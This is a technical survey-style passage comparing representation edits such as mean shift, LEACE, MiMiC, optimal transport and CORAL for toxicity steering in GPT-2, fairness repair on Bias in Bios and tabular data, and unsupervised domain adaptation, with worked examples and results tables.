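Singh and colleagues' gender network was 96.8% accurate. If its errors were random and equally common for both genders, a mean shift would leave 3.2% of the source group unmoved and wrongly move 3.2% of the target group, so the means would still differ by 6.4% of $\delta$. In practice, the network is most likely to misjudge biographies that resemble those of the other gender, so its errors are not random. Guessed labels do have one advantage over true ones, because an edit that uses them depends only on the vector and can't add information about the true label, whereas Oracle LEACE can.

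For text generation, Singh and colleagues' nearest-mean rule is linear and selects every $x$ with

$$\delta^\top\Big(x - \frac{\mu_s + \mu_t}{2}\Big) < 0 ,$$

where $\mu_s$ is the toxic mean and $\mu_t$ the non-toxic one. It controlled generation better than trained classifiers did. One possible reason is that a classifier trained on complete sentences may rely on features that are missing halfway through a sentence.

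Singh and colleagues also tried editing every vector in GPT-2 large. With MiMiC, this cut the toxicity probability from 0.09 to 0.03, the lowest of any edit they tested, but raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 24.2 to 54.0. With the mean shift, it cut the toxicity probability from 0.16 to 0.11 and raised perplexity only from 22.72 to 23.65. The unedited model's perplexity was 22.6.

A one-dimensional example suggests why MiMiC did so much more damage on Wikipedia text, which is mostly non-toxic already and so mostly didn't need editing. The map $3 + 2x$ turns the source $N(0, 1)$ into the target $N(3, 4)$. Applied to the target, it produces $N(9, 16)$, whose mean is 6 too high and whose spread is twice what it should be. A mean shift applied to the target produces $N(6, 4)$, whose mean is 3 too high but whose spread is right. Applying an edit only to the right vectors therefore matters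 more when the edit makes larger changes.

### Fitting on sentences, editing words

Steering methods often learn from one vector per sentence, either the last word's vector or an average over words, but edit the vector at every word.

Averaging over the words in each sentence preserves a group's mean, except that short and long sentences get equal weight, but it reduces the variance. An activation's variance across words is the variance between sentence averages plus the variance within sentences. Suppose the variance between sentences is 1 in the source and 4 in the target, and the variance within sentences is 12 in both. The standard deviations of the sentence averages are 1 and 2, so the fitted slope is about 2. Across words, the standard deviations are $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$ and $\sqrt{16} = 4$, so the correct slope is 1.11. A slope of 2 would give the edited words a standard deviation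 of 7.2 instead of 4.

The range rule has the same problem. In this example, the averages of 500 source sentences would span roughly −3 to 3 around the mean. If the activations are Gaussian, about 40% of individual words fall outside that range, and the edit would skip them. Skipping them may limit the damage from a slope that is too steep, but it also means the edited words don't follow the target distribution.

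Fitting edits to last-word vectors causes a different error when the edits are applied mid-sentence. If being in the middle of a sentence adds the same vector $p$ to the representations of toxic and non-toxic text, a mean shift doesn't change $p$, so a $\delta$ estimated at the last word still works there. MiMiC multiplies the whole vector by its matrix $A$, which turns $p$ into $Ap$ and distorts information unrelated to toxicity. LEACE removes only the part of $p$ that affects its concept score, again by moving the vector along $\delta$. But if the concept is represented differently in the middle of a sentence, all three edits use the wrong $\delta$.

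Fitting on individual words would avoid the mismatch, but words in the same sentence are not independent, so 500 sentences of 20 words each carry less information than 10,000 independent samples. Sentence labels are also unreliable for single words, since most words in a toxic sentence may be harmless.

### Equal distributions can hide wrong pairings

Wrong pairings like the misplaced nurses can occur even with unlimited data and perfect labels. De Lara and Ganassali (2025) point out in *What is a good matching of probability measures?* that infinitely many maps turn one distribution into another whenever both have densities. For example, every rotation of a standard Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged.

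The true counterfactual is the vector that the same input would have had with the concept changed. Computing it requires a map that infers everything else about the input and then recomputes the vector. The two group distributions alone aren't enough to determine this map. De Lara and Ganassali compare the problem to a medical trial, which can show that a treatment helps on average but not whether Alice, who recovered after receiving it, would have recovered without it.

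When nobody knows the causal model, De Lara and colleagues argue for pairing people with counterparts in the target group so that they change as little as possible overall. Changing only a person's gender and leaving everything else fixed can produce unrealistic statements, such as "if I were a woman I would be 190cm tall and weigh 85 kg". Matching the target distribution prevents this. Random pairing would match it too, but we would learn nothing about any individual from it. Keeping people as similar as possible fits the philosopher David Lewis's view that counterfactuals concern the most similar alternative world.

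The most similar vector may still be the wrong one. Take the earlier example of two Gaussian groups in which every coordinate has variance 1 and the correlation between the two coordinates rises from 0 to 0.8. Suppose that in the target group the first coordinate influences the second. The true map could then be

$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (x_1,\; 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2),$$

which sends $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.8)$. Optimal transport sends it to about $(0.89, 0.45)$. Both maps produce exactly the target distribution, but the true one has an average squared move of 0.80, compared with about 0.42 for the cheapest. If the second coordinate influenced the first instead, the true map could be $(0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2,\; x_2)$, which produces the same distribution again.

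With a single coordinate, preserving the order of the values determines the map. De Lara and Ganassali compare three ways of extending this idea to several coordinates: optimal transport, matching the coordinates in a fixed order (as in the map above), and preserving a multivariate version of quantiles. The three agree in one dimension but generally differ in higher ones, and the causal assumptions determine which is appropriate. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) proves that a transport-based method can recover counterfactuals from observational data under certain conditions on the causal model and the smoothness of the distributions, but a good match between the groups does not show that those conditions hold.

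A mean shift has the right form if the causal model is linear and additive. De Lara and Ganassali show that the counterfactual map then adds the same vector to every input, even if the variables influence one another in a loop. De Lara and colleagues found that optimal transport also gives the right counterfactuals in this case, provided that the observed target group is distributed as the source group would be if the concept were changed. They consider this assumption reasonable in typical fairness settings.

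The condition can fail when something else affects both the concept and the rest of the vector. In an example from De Lara and Ganassali, a gene makes people more likely to smoke and also affects their health directly. A person with gene level $X_1$ smokes if $X_1$ plus independent noise is positive, where both are standard Gaussian. Health is $X_1$ plus further mean-zero noise, minus 2 for smokers. Starting to smoke would lower a non-smoker's health by 2 and leave the gene level unchanged. But smokers have higher gene levels on average, by about 1.13, so the observed difference in mean gene level and health is $(1.13, -0.87)$. Adding this vector would change the person's gene level and understate the harm by more than half. Optimal transport between the same observed groups produces the same average move. Similarly, a text's topic affects both how likely it is to be toxic and the rest of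 its representation.

With representations, unlike in Alice's case, we can check the pairing, because we can rewrite an input and run the model again. In the image style experiments, each caption comes with and without style words, so every vector has a known true partner. Linear-AcT ignores these partners because it pairs values by rank, while a mean shift is the same under any pairing. Comparing each edited vector with its true partner would show how often pairing by rank, which moves the values least, is right.

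## What has each kind of edit achieved in fairness work?

Fairness researchers were matching the distributions of groups in tables of data years before anyone steered a language model. Much of this work starts from disparate impact, a US legal doctrine about selection processes that look neutral but have widely different outcomes across groups. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court stopped an employer from using intelligence tests and high school diplomas in hiring because both correlated strongly with race. Under the 80% rule, a common test for disparate impact, the disadvantaged group's selection rate should be more than 80% of the other group's. Statistical parity is stricter and requires equal rates.

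### Repairing one feature at a time

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed changing the data before training a classifier. They take one numerical feature at a time and rank each person within their own group. They look up the value at that rank in every group and replace the person's value with the median of those values, which is the midpoint when there are two groups. This is the quantile map for a single coordinate, except that all groups move to a common distribution.

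In a made-up example, women's test scores have mean 550 and standard deviation 100, while men's have mean 400 and standard deviation 50. The repaired scores have mean 475 and standard deviation 75 in both groups. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both end up with 625.

Shifting both means to 475 would not be enough, because the women's scores would still be twice as spread out as the men's. If the scores are Gaussian, a cut-off of 625 would then select 6.7% of the women but only 0.13% of the men. The men's selection rate would be 2% of the women's, far below 80%.

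Feldman and colleagues tested the repair on several datasets, measuring utility as the average accuracy over the two classes, so that a constant guess scores 50%. Adult Income has 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. Repairing its features by gender lowered utility from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, which has 1,000 people labelled as good or bad credit risks, repairing by age lowered it from about 72% to 50%. They suspect that the labels in German Credit cause the larger loss, since other fairness methods lost accuracy there too. They also point out that some lost accuracy may be desirable if the labels record past discrimination.

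Repairing each feature separately leaves the correlations between features unmatched, and these can still reveal the group. Applying the repair also requires each person's group label, whereas LEACE requires labels only for fitting. Using labels at that stage raises a legal problem. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employer threw out the results of a promotion test because of their disparate impact, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself intentional discrimination against the majority. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that any repair has to deal with this circularity.

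### Moving both groups to a barycentre

To repair several features jointly, del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, transport both groups to their barycentre. Suppose that the groups have shares $p$ and $1-p$ and are a Wasserstein distance $W$ apart. If the first group covers a fraction $t$ of the distance and the second covers the rest, the average squared move is

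$$p\,t^2W^2 + (1-p)(1-t)^2W^2 .$$

This is lowest at $t = 1-p$, where it equals $p(1-p)W^2$. By the triangle inequality, no meeting point off the direct path gives a lower value. In the test score example, $W^2 = 150^2 + 50^2 = 25{,}000$. If the groups are equally large, the value is 6,250 when they meet at the barycentre and 12,500 when one group moves all the way to the other.

Oracle LEACE makes the means of two groups equal by moving each group in proportion to the other's size, so the smaller group moves further. Barycentre repair extends this weighting to the whole distribution.

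Del Barrio and colleagues also bound the loss of accuracy. They assume that the probability of a positive label changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between feature vectors. Repair then raises the lowest achievable error rate by at most $2\sqrt2\,K$ times the root mean square move, which for the barycentre gives

$$2\sqrt2\,K\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;W .$$

The barycentre minimises this bound. The true loss could be much smaller than the bound, so another target distribution might preserve more accuracy.

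They also relate the 80% rule to the total variation distance, TV, between the repaired groups. If a classifier accepts a share $a$ of the disadvantaged group, the ratio of selection rates is at least $1/(1 + \mathrm{TV}/a)$. For a classifier that accepts 10% of that group, a ratio of 80% is guaranteed only if TV is at most 0.025. If the groups are equally large, no probe can then identify the group with more than 51.25% accuracy. Probe accuracy a few points above chance can therefore matter a great deal when few people are selected, although most classifiers will not reach the worst-case ratio.

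### Partial repair

Because full repair can reduce predictive accuracy, Feldman and colleagues also move each value only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to its repaired value, as partial steering does. del Barrio and colleagues show that group membership may remain fully identifiable until $\lambda$ is close to 1. For example, if one group is spread evenly between −11 and −10 and the other between 10 and 11, the partly repaired groups do not overlap until $\lambda$ exceeds $20/21$, so a probe could identify everyone's group even after 95% of the repair.

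They propose random repair instead, which fully repairs each person's data with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The total variation distance is then at most $1-\lambda$, or 0.05 for $\lambda = 0.95$. Random repair is unfair in a different way, because two people with identical data may receive different decisions. In this example, it would also leave 5% of people as identifiable as before.

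### The best prediction under statistical parity

One can also repair a model's predictions instead of its inputs. In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) proved that the most accurate regression under statistical parity is a barycentre of the groups' original predictions.

Let $f$ be the best prediction of a candidate's salary from their CV and group, and let $g$ be any prediction with the same distribution $\nu$ in every group. Using $g$ instead of $f$ adds $\mathbb{E}(f-g)^2$ to the average squared error. Within group $s$, the pair $(f, g)$ is a coupling of $\nu_s$, the distribution of $f$ in that group, with $\nu$. The added error is therefore at least the transport cost:

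$$\mathbb{E}(f-g)^2 \;\ge\; \sum_s p_s\, W_2^2(\nu_s, \nu).$$

By definition, the barycentre is the $\nu$ that minimises the right-hand side. Moving each group's predictions to it by rank makes the two sides equal, so no fair prediction can do better. For two groups, the solution is

$$g = p_s f + (1-p_s)\,t ,$$

where $t$ is the predicted salary at the same rank in the other group. Suppose that 70% of candidates belong to the majority, and that at some rank the model predicts $50,000 for the majority and $40,000 for the minority. Both candidates then get $0.7 \times 50{,}000 + 0.3 \times 40{,}000 = \$47{,}000$. The majority candidate loses $3,000 and the minority candidate gains $7,000, but the average over all candidates stays the same.

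Fitting $f$ requires CVs with known salaries, but the ranking step needs only CVs and group labels. If the smaller group has $N$ such CVs, the largest difference between the groups' cumulative distributions is on average at most $6/\sqrt{N+1}$, or 0.06 for 10,000 CVs. This bound holds for any data and any original predictor. It doesn't depend on the number of features, because the method matches distributions of a single number.

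Chzhen and colleagues note that Le Gouic and colleagues independently derived a similar result in 2020 that also covers vector predictions. The drawback of repairing predictions is having to repeat it for every new task. But if the representations themselves have the same distribution in both groups, every classifier that uses only them satisfies statistical parity.

### Editing the biographies

Singh and colleagues compared several edits on *Bias in Bios*, where the aim is to predict profession equally well for men and women. They moved the men's vectors towards the women's, using a network's predictions of gender, and then trained a new logistic regression to predict profession. They also tested a method by Xian and colleagues (2023) that leaves the vectors unchanged and adjusts the classifier's outputs towards statistical parity, using a relaxed form of optimal transport.

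The table gives the root mean square TPR gap over the 28 professions. This measure gives every profession the same weight, however rare, and counts large gaps more heavily than small ones.

| Edit | BERT: gap | BERT: accuracy | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama2-7b: gap | Llama2-7b: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 0.799 | 0.168 | 0.676 | 0.143 | 0.786 |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 0.797 | 0.093 | 0.670 | 0.133 | 0.795 |
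| Mean shift | 0.141 | 0.797 | 0.094 | 0.670 | 0.139 | 0.797 |
| MiMiC | 0.093 | 0.785 | 0.070 | 0.660 | 0.085 | 0.783 |
| Xian and colleagues | 0.146 | 0.742 | 0.112 | 0.627 | – | – |

MiMiC had the smallest gap in all three models. On BERT and Llama2, it reduced the gap by about 40%, while the mean shift reduced it by 9% and 3%, respectively. Matching the covariances as well as the means lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points. On GPT-2, the mean shift alone reduced the gap by 44% and MiMiC reduced it by 58%, so how much matching the covariances helps depends on the model.

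LEACE and the mean shift gave similar results, as expected, since both equalise only the means. Xian and colleagues' method lost about five points of accuracy on both models and reduced the TPR gap less than MiMiC did. It didn't converge on Llama2. The comparison is a little unfair to this method, because it aims for statistical parity rather than equal TPRs.

### Why retraining brings the gap back

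*LEACE* reports a much larger improvement from the same edit, also on BERT. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, a reduction of 58%, while Singh and colleagues found a fall from 0.155 to 0.137, or 12%. Most of this difference arises because the 0.084 gap is for a profession classifier trained before the edit, while Singh and colleagues always retrained theirs on the edited vectors. With retraining, the gap in *LEACE* was 0.158, a reduction of 20%.

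| Classifier in *LEACE* | TPR gap | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.198 | 79.3% |
| Edited vectors, old classifier | 0.084 | 77.3% |
| Edited vectors, retrained classifier | 0.158 | 78.1% |

A classifier trained on the original vectors can use gender as a clue to profession, for example by giving women's biographies a higher nurse score. The correlation between a profession's TPR gap and its share of women was 0.867 before the edit. It fell to 0.392 when the same classifier was applied to the edited vectors, since its weights relied partly on information that LEACE had removed. A new classifier trained on the edited vectors can find substitutes for that information, because male and female nurses can still have different means and retraining can pick up features that work better for one gender than for the other.

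### Equal average scores, unequal TPRs

Equal group means give men and women the same average score from any linear classifier, but not the same TPR. Suppose a classifier calls someone a surgeon if the score $w^\top H + b$ is above zero. The TPR for male surgeons is

$$\Pr(w^\top H + b > 0 \mid \text{surgeon, man}) .$$

This is the share of male surgeons above a threshold, rather than an average over all men. Either difference alone is enough to remove the link.

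For example, suppose half of each gender are surgeons and half are nurses. On one coordinate, male surgeons are centred at 3 and male nurses at −3, while female surgeons are centred at 1 and female nurses at −1. Each group is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The overall mean is 0 for both genders, so a mean shift and LEACE change nothing. A threshold at zero correctly classifies 99.9% of the male surgeons but only 84.1% of the female ones.

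Matching more of the distribution doesn't reduce the TPR gap here. The men's variance is 10 and the women's is 2, so MiMiC multiplies the men's values by about 0.45, which leaves every sign unchanged. The optimal transport map to the women's whole distribution also leaves every sign unchanged, because both distributions are symmetric around zero. After that edit, any classifier selects equal shares of men and women as surgeons, but the TPR gap at the threshold of zero is still 16 percentage points.

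Men and women would have equal TPRs if their vectors had the same distribution within each profession. An edit fitted separately for each profession could achieve this on the training data, but a new biography's profession isn't yet known, so there is no way to tell which edit to apply. MiMiC's smaller TPR gaps are therefore an experimental finding that no theorem guarantees. They suggest that in these models, men's and women's vectors differ in spread as well as in mean, in ways that many professions share.

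### With an old classifier, the ranking reverses

In 2026, Simai and colleagues repeated the comparison using classifiers trained on the original vectors, without retraining them. They moved women's vectors to the men's distribution using a mean shift, MiMiC, and their own conditional autoencoder, which decodes each vector with the other gender label.

| Model | Mean shift: gap | Mean shift: accuracy | MiMiC: gap | MiMiC: accuracy | Autoencoder: gap | Autoencoder: accuracy |
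|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.109 | 78.2% | 0.154 | 74.0% | 0.105 | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.115 | 84.2% | 0.178 | 78.1% | 0.110 | 83.7% |
| LLaMA | 0.100 | 82.3% | 0.141 | 77.1% | 0.097 | 81.8% |

MiMiC now had the largest gap and the lowest accuracy in every model. Weak steering does not explain this, because after each of the three edits an existing gender classifier labeled more than 99% of the women as men. A likelier reason is that MiMiC multiplies each vector by a matrix, which changes features that the old profession classifier relies on, while a mean shift preserves the differences between the women's vectors. A retrained classifier can adapt to the changed features. Because only the women's vectors moved, all the extra errors fell on women, which can itself widen the gap.

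The two studies also differ in their classifiers, since Simai and colleagues used a network with five hidden layers instead of logistic regression. But all three papers show the same pattern on BERT. Edits that match only the means left gaps of 0.084 and 0.109 with an old classifier, and between 0.137 and 0.158 with a retrained one. The evidence therefore favours matching the means for a classifier already in use, while covariance matching has worked better when someone trains a new classifier afterwards.

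The autoencoder's advantage over the mean shift is at most 0.005, too small to justify the extra training on this evidence alone. Its advantage is clearer in erasure. On tweets labelled by sentiment and dialect, Simai and colleagues measured the difference in predicted sentiment rates between the two dialect groups. When that difference was about 0.03, sentiment accuracy was 69% with their codes, 67% with supervised Obliviator and 60% with the unsupervised version. Always guessing the more common sentiment would give about 55%. They warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee", partly because a protected attribute can be entangled with content that the task needs.

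### Which kind of fairness does each edit serve?

The table shows what follows if each edit meets its goal exactly.

| Edit | What it makes equal between groups | What this guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift, LEACE | Means | Every linear score has the same average |
| MiMiC | Means and covariances | Every linear score has the same average and variance |
| Quantile repair of each feature | Each feature's distribution | Statistical parity for decisions based on one feature |
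| Barycentre repair of the vectors | Whole distribution | Statistical parity for every classifier |
| Barycentre of predictions | Distribution of one model's predictions | Statistical parity for that model |
| Matching within each task class | Distribution among true members of each class | Equal TPRs for every classifier |

MiMiC comes close to statistical parity for a linear classifier if its scores are roughly Gaussian, because the mean and variance then determine the share above any threshold. Linear scores are often roughly Gaussian when they sum many coordinates and none dominates.

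*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) takes a barycentre of the groups' predictions separately for each value of another variable. Among people who share that value, the predictions then have the same distribution in every group. Groups can still differ overall in ways that the variable explains, so choosing the variable is a moral decision as well as a statistical one. For the biographies, the true profession could not be this variable, because the classifier has to predict it. Statistical parity also conflicts with accuracy when professions are unevenly divided between men and women.

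### Whose distribution becomes the standard?

Editing one group's representations to match another's treats the second group as the norm. Singh and colleagues write that they steered men's biographies towards women's for convenience and without normative intent, but acknowledge that such choices may reinforce harmful gender norms. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) also edits only one group. It changes the disadvantaged group's features before they reach an existing classifier, so any distortion from the edit affects only people who were already worse off.

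Moving both groups to a barycentre avoids choosing either as the standard, but if the groups are weighted by size, a much smaller group moves much farther. A minority that makes up 10% of the population moves 90% of the distance $W$ between the groups. The average squared distance moved is then $0.09\,W^2$, only slightly less than the $0.10\,W^2$ for moving the minority all the way. Weighting the groups equally makes both move halfway, but raises the average to $0.25\,W^2$.

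Arguably, the choice of standard matters less than it seems. If we move the women's vectors onto the men's with MiMiC and then apply the map from men to women to everybody, the result is the same as if we had moved only the men. Logistic regression can absorb an affine map into its weights, so without regularisation a retrained classifier would make the same decisions either way. The same applies to moving two Gaussian groups to their barycentre, which is another affine re-encoding of the same vectors. This fits preliminary experiments by Singh and colleagues, in which the direction of the edit made little difference.

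The argument does not apply to an old classifier, whose weights cannot adjust to the new standard. It also does not apply when the edited number is itself the decision. In the salary example, both candidates would receive $50,000 if the minority were moved to the majority's distribution, $40,000 if the majority were moved to the minority's, and $47,000 if both groups were moved to the barycentre.

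## What has each kind of edit achieved in domain adaptation?

Unsupervised domain adaptation uses labelled examples from a source domain and unlabelled examples from a target domain to build a classifier for the target. The usual edit moves the source vectors onto the target's distribution. A classifier trained on the moved vectors with their original labels can then be applied to the unedited target vectors. Each vector's domain is known, so it doesn't have to be predicted.

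Without target labels, an edit can compare the two domains' vectors but not how labels relate to them, so every method relies on an assumption about the shift. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, some inputs become more common, but a given vector has the same label probabilities as before. Under label shift, the classes change in frequency but each class looks the same. Under conditional shift, the classes look different, for example because a new camera changes the colours in every photograph. Under subspace shift, the domains agree once we ignore certain directions. Moving vectors suits conditional shift best. For covariate and label shift, a common alternative is to keep the source vectors as they are and reweight them in training.

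Some methods edit fixed vectors, while others train the encoder, the network that produces the vectors, until the domains look alike. The encoder can do this by discarding information, so results for one approach may not apply to the other.

### Matching the means

If the new domain adds the same vector to every representation, a mean shift aligns the domains exactly. Subtracting each domain's mean from its vectors has the same effect on any comparison between them. This centring is the same as Oracle LEACE up to a constant. It requires group labels, but that isn't a problem in domain adaptation.

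The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) reduces to the same comparison if the kernel is linear. With $k(x, y) = x^\top y$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \lVert\mu_s\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_t\rVert^2 - 2\,\mu_s^\top\mu_t = \lVert\mu_s - \mu_t\rVert^2 .$$

*Deep Domain Confusion* (2014) trains an image network to classify source images while keeping the MMD between the domains small. It also uses MMD to choose which layer to align and how wide to make it. *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Domain Adaptation Techniques for Image Recognition* (2021) writes this MMD as the distance between the domains' mean activations, and the total loss as the classification loss plus $\lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$.

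An early test used Office, a set of photographs of 31 kinds of object from Amazon product pages, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2015) reports that Deep Domain Confusion, trained with labels from the Amazon photographs, recognised 59.4% of the webcam objects, compared with 53.0% for a similar network without adaptation.

### Removing language and source from text embeddings

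More recent evidence for matching means comes from frozen text embeddings. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to remove information about a text's language or source from its embedding. They wanted texts about the same thing to be close together wherever they came from, rather than to transfer a classifier.

One test used Swiss court summaries in German, French and Italian. For each pair of languages, the researchers pooled 1,024 translated pairs with 1,760 unpaired summaries, fitted LEACE to the language labels, and measured how often a paired summary's nearest neighbour was its translation. For German and Italian, erasing the language raised this rate from 17.5% to 82.6% with the multilingual model E5-large, but only from 0.3% to 2.3% with MiniLM, a small English model. Erasure cannot help much if the model never placed translations in corresponding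 positions.

Equal means can matter a great deal for search. Suppose translating a text adds the vector $\delta$ to its embedding, and the closest other text in the same language is at distance $r$. If $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is larger than $r$, the search returns the wrong text every time. Removing $\delta$ puts the translation at distance zero. In line with this, Fan and colleagues found larger gains where a single direction explained more of the variance in the embeddings, with a correlation of 0.79 across their settings.

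They also clustered congressional bill summaries and newspaper articles that shared a set of 21 topics. Purity, the share of texts that belong to their cluster's most common topic, rose in all ten embedding models, for example from 0.380 to 0.549 in GIST-small. The fitted erasers did not reduce average performance on unrelated search benchmarks. This is plausible because erasing a two-valued label removes only one dimension.

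LEACE didn't help when the label was one of dozens of news sources, many with only a handful of articles. The mean of a few articles mostly reflects their topics, so LEACE may have erased topic information along with the source. Fan and colleagues also cite mixed results from a 2024 study that used LEACE to remove language information in search tasks. They suggest that matching short queries to long documents may benefit less than matching documents to each other.

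### Matching each feature's mean and variance

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which standardise each feature and then apply a learned scale and offset. During training, a layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch. At test time, as *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016) explains, it normally uses statistics from the whole training set. The paper's method, AdaBN, uses the target domain's statistics instead. If a feature has mean $m_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ in the source, and $m_t$ and $\sigma_t$ in the target, this has the same effect as leaving the layer alone and feeding it

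$$x' = m_s + \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t}\,(x - m_t) .$$

AdaBN therefore applies a separate Gaussian transport map to each feature, from the target to the source. It needs no target labels or tuning. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes AdaBN as assuming that the weights contain knowledge of the task and the normalisation statistics contain knowledge of the domain. This assumption might hold for a new camera that changes contrast, but it would not hold for one that changes how features vary together.

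Sun and colleagues measured how much such correlations can matter. They standardised image features to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the domains differed mainly in their correlations and the finer shape of their distributions. A linear classifier without further adaptation averaged 37.8% accuracy over 12 shifts between four sets of photographs. Matching the covariances raised this to 46.7%.

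### CORAL and the Gaussian transport map

The method behind this gain is CORAL (correlation alignment). It whitens the source vectors and then "recolours" them with the target's covariance. For centred vectors,

$$x \mapsto M x, \qquad M = \Sigma_t^{1/2}\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2} .$$

The Gaussian transport map, with matrix $A$, also turns $\Sigma_s$ into $\Sigma_t$, but $A$ is always symmetric and $M$ usually isn't. $M$ is a product of two symmetric matrices, so it is symmetric only if they commute. The two maps therefore agree exactly when the covariances have the same principal axes, which includes every one-dimensional case.

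Suppose, for example, that both domains have variance 9 along their long axis and 1 along their short axis, and that the target's axes are turned by 45 degrees:

$$\Sigma_s = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Sigma_t = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.67 & 1 \\ 0.33 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.73 & 0.49 \\ 0.49 & 1.70 \end{pmatrix}.$$

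Both matrices produce the target covariance. The average squared distance moved is 4.00 with CORAL and 3.51 with the transport map. CORAL's objective measures only the difference between covariances, not the distance moved, so minimising it does not favour the map with the smaller move.

Sun and colleagues add 1 to every variance before whitening and recolouring, because they often have far fewer images than features (795 against 4,096 in one case). If a direction's variance is 100 in the source and 400 in the target, CORAL stretches it by a factor of 1.99, close to the correct factor of 2. If the variances are 0.01 and 0.04, the correct factor is still 2, but CORAL stretches by only 1.01. CORAL therefore matches the covariance mainly in high-variance directions.

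CORAL's formula also assumes that both means are zero. If they are not, multiplying by $M$ does not generally bring the source mean to the target mean, whereas the Gaussian transport map also matches the means. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) lists another limitation, that the method may not preserve structure beyond the covariance.

### Optimal transport with class labels

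Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015) match whole distributions in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*. They assume that an unknown map $T$ carries the source to the target and preserves labels, so that $P_s(y \mid x) = P_t(y \mid T(x))$. They estimate $T$ by computing the optimal transport coupling between the two samples and sending each source vector to the average of its destinations.

The researchers prove that this recovers $T$ exactly if the target sample consists of the source vectors after an affine map $x \mapsto Ax + b$, where $A$ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, which excludes rotations. In a simulation with two interlocking crescents, one per class, they rotated the target by various angles. At 40 degrees, transport reduced the error rate from 31% to 11%. At 90 degrees, it still misclassified about half of the points. They note that rotating the source in the opposite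 direction would have produced a similar distribution with the labels swapped.

Source labels can help to avoid wrong pairings. To the transport problem with an entropy term, Courty and colleagues add the penalty

$$\eta\sum_j\sum_c \lVert P_{c,j}\rVert ,$$

where $P_{c,j}$ is the list of masses that target vector $j$ receives from source vectors of class $c$. The penalty discourages a target vector from receiving mass from several classes. If it receives 0.5 from each of two source vectors, the inner sum is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ when their classes differ and $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$ when they are the same. In the crescent example, this reduced the error at 40 degrees to 1.3%. The method also assumes that both domains have the same class proportions, although Courty and colleagues consider small deviations harmless.

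They then tested transport on images, labelling each target image with the class of its nearest transported source image. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Task | No adaptation | Exact transport | With entropy term | With entropy and class terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 shifts | 48.7 | 50.0 | 59.2 | 63.9 |
| Faces, 12 shifts | 26.2 | 50.5 | 54.9 | 55.9 |
| Objects, 12 shifts | 28.5 | 36.7 | 42.3 | 47.7 |

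The researchers tuned the strengths of the entropy and class terms for accuracy on labelled target images, which a real user wouldn't have. Exact transport has no such settings, so some of the regularised versions' advantage may come from this tuning.

### Training the encoder to align the domains

Encoder training can use the same hierarchy of statistics. With the kernel $(1 + x^\top y)^2$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 2\,\lVert\mu_s - \mu_t\rVert^2 + \big\lVert \mathbb{E}[XX^\top] - \mathbb{E}[YY^\top] \big\rVert^2 ,$$

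where $X$ is a source vector and $Y$ a target vector. If both means are zero, only the difference in covariances remains, and Sun and colleagues point out the similarity to CORAL's objective. A Gaussian kernel compares the whole distributions, and the deep adaptation network (DAN) trains several layers with a combination of kernels.

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, added a covariance penalty to a network's training loss. *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives it as

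$$\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert\Sigma_s - \Sigma_t\rVert^2 ,$$

where $d$ is the number of features. An encoder can reduce this penalty without aligning anything. If it divides all its activations by 10, the covariances shrink by a factor of 100 and the penalty by a factor of 10,000. The classifier can undo the change by multiplying its weights by 10. An edit to fixed vectors can't do this, because the target vectors stay where they are.

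Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) replace the distance with an opponent. A discriminator tries to tell source vectors from target vectors, and the encoder tries to make it fail while still helping the classifier:

$$\min_{\text{encoder, classifier}} \; \max_{\text{discriminator}} \; L_{\text{class}} - \lambda L_{\text{domain}} .$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's loss on source labels and $L_{\text{domain}}$ is the discriminator's loss. The discriminator is a probe, so its failure to tell the domains apart is only weak evidence that the two distributions are equal. The encoder could also map one target class onto a different source class, and the discriminator would not detect the mismatch.

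The early results already gave reasons for caution. The table shows accuracy on three Office shifts, as collected by Sun and colleagues.

| Method | Amazon to webcam | SLR to webcam | Webcam to SLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.0 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| Deep Domain Confusion (trained) | 59.4 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| DAN (trained) | 66.0 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| Adversarial (trained) | 67.3 | 94.0 | 93.7 |
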